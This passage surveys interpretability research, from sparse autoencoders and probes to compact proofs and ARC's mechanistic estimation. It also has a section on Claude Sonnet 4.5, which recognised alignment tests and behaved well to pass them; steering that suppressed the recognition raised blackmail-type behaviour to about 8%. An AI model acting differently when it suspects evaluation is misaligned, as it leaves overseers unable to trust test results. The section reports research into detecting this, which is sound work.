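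Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that, at a realistic scale of a million concepts with 100 present at once, a nonlinear method needs a layer of about 920 numbers to recover the concepts, while a linear method needs about 20,000. A layer in a typical language model has about 4,000. These figures come from formulas that leave out constant factors, so they show a large gap but not its exact size.

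To test the idea, the researchers generated artificial activations from known concepts and held back some combinations of concepts. They compared several methods of finding which concepts were present, training the same kind of classifier on each method's output. The best method used the true dictionary of directions and searched separately for a few directions that could be combined to reconstruct each activation. Its accuracy on unseen combinations was about 0.97 with between 50 and 10,000 concepts.

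Without the true dictionary, the method has to learn one. With up to 500 concepts, an older technique for learning dictionaries reached 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe on the raw activations. With many more concepts, it learned the directions badly and scored below the probe. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size, and extra training data didn't help them catch up.

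To find out whether the encoder or the dictionary was at fault, the researchers kept each autoencoder's dictionary but replaced the encoder's single pass with the full search. This made little difference, so the dictionary was mainly at fault. This fits a result in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), where sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data.

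These experiments distinguish two claims that the probing results do not. The first is that sparse autoencoders, as currently trained, explain activations well enough to predict new cases. The evidence is mostly against this. The second is that a correct explanation would predict new cases, and in these experiments the true dictionary did so almost perfectly. This was an easy test, though, because the researchers built the data from a few concepts added together. Nobody knows how closely a language model's activations follow that pattern.

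Tests on real models have not settled this. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the older dictionary method averaged 95.8% accuracy, a linear probe on raw activations 95.6% and a sparse autoencoder 94.6%. The differences are small, and the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, no public natural-language benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts from training.

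### Finding what nobody was looking for

A probe needs a label, so someone must already suspect that a concept matters. Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, says in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses nobody expected. They do worse than linear probes and steering when the researcher already knows which concept to detect or change.

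Researchers made one such discovery while studying hallucination, in which language models make up facts. They came across features that seemed to respond to a person or thing only if the model knew facts about it, and others that seemed to respond only if it didn't. They then steered the model with these features. Some made it invent answers where it would otherwise have said "I don't know", and others made it say "I don't know" to simple questions. This was a fairly demanding test because the researchers had found the features without using information about whether the model declined to answer.

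In physics, studying a network's internals led researchers to build something new. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a network that estimates the direction a neutrino came from, using simulated data for the IceCube detector in the Antarctic ice. With a sparse autoencoder, they found features for signal quality, event brightness and other physical properties. The part of the network that outputs the direction hardly used these features, and removing them left its estimates essentially unchanged.

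The researchers then trained a second output on the same activations to predict how far off each direction estimate would be. Among the 20% of events that this output rated most reliable, the median error was 3.2 degrees. When they instead chose 20% of events by the best single detector measurement, the median error was 20.2 degrees. Interventions confirmed that the second output, unlike the first, uses the features for quality and brightness.

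This prediction is useful because it tells a physicist which of the network's answers to trust. But the new output takes the whole activation as input, so anyone could have trained it without a sparse autoencoder. The analysis contributed the idea that the activations held useful information. A single detector measurement is also a weak baseline. The test events came from the same simulation as the rest, so the result doesn't show that the new output would work on a different kind of event.

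Claims of discovery also need a comparison with ordinary methods. In a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that scored 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. This led them to discover that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, a flaw in the dataset. A classifier that had learned this difference would probably fail on other texts. However, when they ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so it would have led them to the same flaw.

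Another of their features responded to ungrammatical sentences, and often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels. The feature and the ordinary probe were about equally accurate across all the sentences. The feature was more accurate on the contradicted ones, which suggests that this readable feature had captured grammar itself instead of copying the labels, but it must have been less accurate on the rest. The ordinary probe had also indicated that some of the labels were wrong.

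### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The pragmatic team's main example concerns inputs that are very hard to make realistic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail. According to Google DeepMind, the measured rate of such behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. The results were therefore weak evidence of what it would do when it did not suspect a test.

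Anthropic's researchers computed a steering direction from pairs of prompts. According to Nanda, one prompt told the model that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. When the researchers subtracted the difference between the two activations while the model worked, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects on the model's behaviour in scenarios designed to tempt it and in longer, multi-turn audits.

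The researchers also used sparse autoencoders. Hua, who has worked on a similar project, reports that features related to evaluation became more active later in training, and that the researchers steered with these features as well as with pairs of prompts. But Google DeepMind's team says the best method was a direction from a single pair of prompts, as one would expect from Nanda's distinction between finding a concept and changing it.

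The team classifies this as using a model's internals "primarily for control, not understanding". That is fair in that nobody explained how the model recognises a test or how this alters its choices. But the experiment also tested whether the model behaves well in tests partly because it recognises them. If so, suppressing the recognition should make its behaviour worse, and in some scenarios it did. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the recognition "influences some of its alignment-relevant behavior", even when the model doesn't mention it.

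Another possible explanation is that the steering direction includes some concepts related to misbehaviour, which could have produced the 8% even in a model that would never otherwise misbehave. Google DeepMind's team raises this possibility but doesn't think it happened. One way to check would be to apply the same steering to prompts that the model does not take for tests. If the model refrains from misbehaving because it recognises tests, the steering should change little on these prompts, whereas a direction that carries misbehaviour should increase it on all prompts.

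The team also found that several steering directions completely stopped the model from saying that it was in a test, yet did not lead to blackmail. These directions may have suppressed only the statements while the model still recognised the test, or recognition may be just one of several things that keep the model from blackmail. The two possibilities imply different rates of misbehaviour in real use, and a researcher would need to know more about the mechanism to tell which is right.

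The 8% figure shows that the 0% depended on something inside the model that steering could change. It doesn't establish how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves outside tests. To use it as a forecast, researchers would have to show that a steered model in a test behaves like an unsteered model in real use. Transformer notes that even with the recognition suppressed, the model was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

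Researchers can check this with artificial cases. Hua describes training models to act differently under evaluation, so that the researchers know what each model does when it does not detect a test. They can then steer the model during a test and see whether the known behaviour appears. A steering method that passed this check on many such models would deserve more trust on a model whose behaviour was not deliberately trained, though deliberately trained behaviour may be easier to bring out than behaviour that arose during ordinary training.

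## How long an explanation must be to predict accurately

Two lines of research measure how much a partial account of a network leaves out. Both use the account to calculate how well the network performs on average, and count how much computation the calculation takes. In one, the calculation must prove that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value, while in the other a good estimate is enough.

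### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head and no MLP layers. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of sequences.

The researchers then tried to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy. Each proof consists of a program that reads the weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short and covers every network of this design, so the length of a proof is essentially the number of operations the program performs.

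A program that always returns 0 gives a valid proof but no information about the network. At the other extreme, a program can run the network on all $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ sequences and count the right answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) operations. Adding a fifth number to the sequences would make it about 80 times longer.

A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works. The attention head attends mostly to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, so in the sequence 40, 38, 38, 38, the 40 gets nearly 12 times as much attention as each 38, or 80% of the total.

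The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies, so the program doesn't have to check every sequence. Take the sequence 50, 30, 20, 10. If the network outputs 50 on every sequence that ends in 10, has 50 as its largest number and uses at most one of the other two numbers, it must also output 50 on the original. The program therefore only has to check about 87,000 combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. This proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%.

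To shorten the proof further, the program has to avoid checking even these combinations one by one. It can group together all numbers well below the largest, for example, and assume that the network always faces the worst of them:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (%) | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92 | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Three numbers at a time | 95.3 | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
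| Grouped numbers | 70.2 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Grouped numbers, cruder bound on sums | 34.9 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |

The last column counts the unexplained dimensions, which are the values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, given the structure the proof assumes. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of $2^{24}$ sequences, or $2^{30}$ in total. Across all 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained.

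The two bottom rows take about the same number of operations, but one guarantees twice the accuracy of the other. The difference comes from how the program bounds a sum. Suppose it has to find the smallest possible value of $f + g$, where $f = 10y$, $g = -10y + z$, and $y$ and $z$ are each 0 or 1. The sum is $z$, so the answer is 0. If the program minimises $f$ and $g$ separately, it gets 0 (at $y = 0$) and $-10$ (at $y = 1$), which add up to $-10$. If it first moves the part of $g$ that depends only on $y$ into $f$, it gets the right answer. Choosing this step requires knowing that $g$ depends mainly on $y$.

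Gross and colleagues also compared networks while keeping the proof strategy fixed. Some of their proofs replace the attention pattern with its single largest component, and these gave tighter bounds for networks in which that component was more dominant. So a more faithful explanation of the same length can improve the guarantee, just as a longer proof can.

### Why small errors ruin a proof

OpenAI's team tested circuits in its sparse networks by setting everything outside each circuit to its average value. A proof has to use the worst possible value for whatever it doesn't explain, which can be very far from the average.

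Suppose a network adds up 100 small errors, each $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. If their signs are unrelated, the total is typically about $0.01 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.1$, but in the worst case it is 1. If the network then multiplies three such totals, the typical result is about 0.001 and the worst case is still 1. A proof has to allow for the worst case unless it includes a reason why the signs are unrelated.

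Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified each of the matrices that determine attention. The error in the product was small, but their bound on it was orders of magnitude larger, which made their guarantee trivial. They could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, but they were trying to save that computation. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up.

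This problem gets worse in deeper networks because errors can compound across layers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that finds features shared between layers. Earlier proofs had to be worked out by hand for each network and task. In the new proof, each layer can multiply the error from earlier layers and then adds new error, which in MLP layers comes from several features acting on the same neuron. If each layer doubles the error and adds 0.01, the bound after ten layers is $0.01 \times (2^{10} - 1)$, or about 10.

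*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends compact proofs beyond the first network to MLP layers in networks that do clock arithmetic. The goal is a check whose number of steps grows with the number of weights plus the number of inputs. For a layer with 10,000 weights and 10,000 possible inputs, that would be about 20,000 steps, compared with 100 million for running the layer on every input. But these are toy tasks, and Gross and colleagues say their own proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights.

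*Evaluating Explanations* treats compact proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation of a network on both accuracy and simplicity. But for a large network, a poor grade might reflect the difficulty of proof more than the quality of the explanation. An explanation could identify everything that matters and still yield a guaranteed accuracy near zero, because nobody can prove that the remaining errors cancel.

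### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded the work on compact proofs, concluded that proofs are too strict for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the problem to the digits of $\pi$. Everyone expects a tenth of them to be zeros, though nobody can prove it, because nobody knows of a pattern that favours any digit. ARC proposes to reason about networks in the same way, assuming no structure except what someone has pointed out and revising the answer when someone finds more. ARC's estimate for the largest-of-four network roughly follows the three-numbers proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them, and comes much closer to the true accuracy.

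ARC now calls this a mechanistic estimate, which means an estimate of a network's average behaviour that someone deduces from its structure instead of inferring it from samples. Consider a unit that outputs $\max(0,\ 3x_1 + 4x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The weighted sum is also normal, with standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$, so the unit's average output is

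$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1.99.$$

This uses only the weights and the distribution of the inputs. Averaging the unit's outputs on 1,000 random inputs instead would typically give an error of about 0.09.

A mechanistic estimator may run the network on some inputs, but it must not assume that other inputs would give similar outputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a network whose structure suggests an average output of 0, but which outputs 1 on all of the 100 inputs that someone checks. A sampler would conclude that the average is 1. If there are about a million possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator with no further explanation should answer 0.0001, because it still uses an average of 0 for the unchecked inputs. That can be a terrible estimate. ARC thinks that if the network always outputs 1, there is a reason, and the explanation should include it.

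### Counting surprise

ARC measures how much an explanation accounts for by counting surprise in bits, where an event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The total has two parts:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first part counts the coincidences the explanation itself relies on, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains given the explanation. The two parts correspond roughly to a proof's length and the looseness of its bound, but they can be added because both are in bits.

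ARC's worked example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs "true" for all 256 possible input combinations. Without an explanation, each output counts as a coin flip that came up "true", which adds one bit, so the total is 256 bits.

Now suppose someone notices that the final gate is an OR. Saying so takes 1 bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is $256 \times \log_2(4/3) \approx 106$ bits, and the total falls to about 107 bits.

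Finally, suppose they notice that the top and bottom halves of the circuit mirror each other. Wherever the top has an AND, the bottom has an OR, and vice versa, and the NOT gates follow a matching pattern. The bottom half therefore always computes the opposite of the top half, and "this or its opposite" is always true. Checking the mirroring takes 7 bits for the pairs of gates and 15 for the NOT pattern. No surprise remains, so the total is $1 + 15 + 7 = 23$ bits.

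ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of selection used to produce the network. By this standard, an explanation does not have to be elegant. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, a lookup table is a good enough explanation as long as no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

### Competing with random samples

ARC increasingly uses a simpler test, which is whether an estimate beats random sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network is 95% accurate and someone checks it on 1,000 random inputs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

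$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{1000}} \approx 0.0069,$$

or about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that takes as much computation as 1,000 runs should therefore be off by no more than that. One estimate might be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many networks, for example by adding noise to the weights.

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always pass this test. For every network design, there should be an estimator $G$, and for every setting of the weights $\theta$, an explanation $\pi$ whose length is at most proportional to the number of weights. Given $\theta$ and $\pi$, $G$ should take about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network $M_\theta$ and be at least as accurate as sampling with that many runs.

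In this form, the principle has a loophole, because $\pi$ could simply state the average. ARC closes it by splitting the input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$, and asking for the average over $x$ in a randomly chosen context:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

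The right-hand side is the expected squared error from $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The two-bit network shows why contexts matter. Its average output is 1/2, which both "output $a$" and "output $b$" predict correctly. But if the context is $a$ and the remainder is $b$, the network's average in each context is $a$, while "output $b$" still predicts 1/2. A single sample would predict better than "output $b$" because the network's output does not vary with $b$.

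A summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes the principle as offering a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. The definition is not yet fully formal, because the principle also requires $G$ to be mechanistic, and ARC has only an informal account of what that means. The principle only requires that an explanation exist. In a more practical version, an algorithm has to find the explanation while the network trains, without taking much longer than the training.

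The best evidence for the principle so far comes from untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start from the distribution of the inputs and approximate how each layer transforms it, much as in the single-unit example. The activations are no longer exactly normal after the first layer, so the method also tracks the most important departures from normality.

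In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of this method were around 10 to 100 times better than sampling for the same number of operations. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked the finest detail. They did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, although that many samples would probably not include even one such event.

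Random weights have no learned structure to explain, so no $\pi$ was needed. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction, and ARC expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. The current method ignores some departures from normality that training can make important. In practice, it is often slower than sampling because ARC has not optimised it for real hardware.

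### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

In January 2026, ARC released a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, most of which nobody fully understands. ARC's *AlgZoo* discusses three of them in detail. Each reads a sequence of numbers one at a time and has to output the position of the second largest:

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
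|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 1 error in 13,000 | Fully understood, with about 40 bits of surprise |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood; the estimate roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not understood; no competitive estimate |

ARC showed that the smallest network, which has to pick the second largest (that is, the smaller) of two numbers, compares them with a formula whose six cases depend on the numbers' signs and relative sizes. The formula is always right in four of the cases. In the other two, it weights the numbers almost equally, to within about 1 part in $2^{11}$, so it errs only when they are nearly the same. This gives an error rate of about 1 in $2\pi \times 2^{11}$, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

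This analysis checks every case, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. For the 432-parameter network, it had to look for features instead. One of the 16 neurons approximately stores the largest number before the latest input, and another stores how far the latest input exceeds that number. Three more use these two to calculate the largest number when one of the recent inputs is left out. If the input left out is the largest, the result is the second largest number.

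ARC used the same idea to design by hand a network that is 99% accurate, but this design has 22 neurons and doesn't correspond to most of the trained network. The other 11 neurons are mostly more densely connected, and ARC has not worked out how the errors in its approximations affect the result. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if an estimate for this network matched sampling.

Readers attempted the challenge in the comments on *AlgZoo* (2026). One found that the activations of four neurons depend almost linearly on the two largest numbers so far, with coefficients that change with the time since the largest one appeared. This formula explained 99.2% of the variance overall, but only about 95% on some subsets. Another reader described the network's state as moving along a spiral, with an angle that indicates the position of the second-largest number. A shift about a quarter as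 large separates the cases where the largest number came first from those where it came second.

The second reader was asked to use this account to estimate the network's accuracy. The reader worked out which units are active at each step and derived a separate linear formula for each pair of positions, but did not produce an estimate. To simplify the problem, the reader had set every input except the two largest to zero, and the network is 100% accurate on such inputs. Its errors on ordinary sequences must therefore depend on the eight numbers that the simplification removes. An estimate of 100% would be wrong by 4.7 points, which is the typical error when estimating accuracy from only about 20 sampled inputs. An account can describe a network's main mechanism well and still predict its accuracy less precisely than testing it on a few dozen inputs.

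### Explanations that nobody can read

ARC wants explanations of large networks that an algorithm would use to answer questions about those networks, and it does not expect people to read them. It says an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher says the hope is for a network with a trillion parameters to have a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, want explanations to grow more slowly than the networks they describe.

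ARC's approach doesn't require an explanation to be shorter than the network, so the argument that any shorter explanation must be wrong somewhere doesn't apply. The estimator must still deduce its predictions from the network's structure, but ARC gives up the goal of humans understanding the explanation. ARC calls the approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but accepts that it is "perhaps not" interpretability.

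An explanation as long as the network's weights could still be useful, even though the weights are already a complete and unreadable account of the network. The weights let someone calculate the output on one input at a time, while an explanation of ARC's kind would give averages over more inputs than anyone could run, including the probability of a rare failure. The earlier definition of explanatory power also includes forms that only a stated procedure can use. It is less clear whether these explanations would show which internal variables produce a behaviour, because the principle tests only averages of the output. Researchers could test this more directly by also asking for averages after interventions on those variables.

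A more serious objection is that parts of the explanation may be bare assertions. ARC does not require the estimator to be able to check $\pi$. Suppose a training procedure tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. An algorithm that tracked the training could output this fact, but not a short argument for it that the estimator could verify. This output would make the prediction accurate and correctly describe how the network was selected, but it would not identify anything in the network that makes the average high.

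David Matolcsi, who left ARC in January 2025, argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that some phenomena have no real explanation. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text does. He doubts that there is a principled way to separate facts like this from behaviour that needs explaining. An ARC researcher replies that anything purely computational needs an explanation, such as how much less often a chess network wins after losing its queen. Only facts about the data, such as "Obama" following "Barack", can be taken from observation, and ARC would prefer the simplest facts from which it can derive the network's behaviour. This position is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised, but nobody has yet tested it on a network trained on real text.

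It is also uncertain whether anyone can find these explanations. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, wrote in June 2026 that ARC did not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", meaning problems that involve identifying learned structure and using it in an estimate. He also noted that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, nobody could feasibly find the explanation by studying the finished network, which is one reason ARC wants to build the explanation during training.

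Even if ARC succeeds, people would lose some of the benefits of a readable explanation. After analysing the 10-parameter network, ARC could write down weights, all $+1$ or $-1$, that never make a mistake. Its analysis of the 32-parameter network led to a hand-built version that is 99.99% accurate. An algorithm might make such improvements without anyone understanding them, because it can adjust a network's weights to improve a mechanistic estimate of its performance. Wu and colleagues successfully trained a small network this way to imitate another, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.
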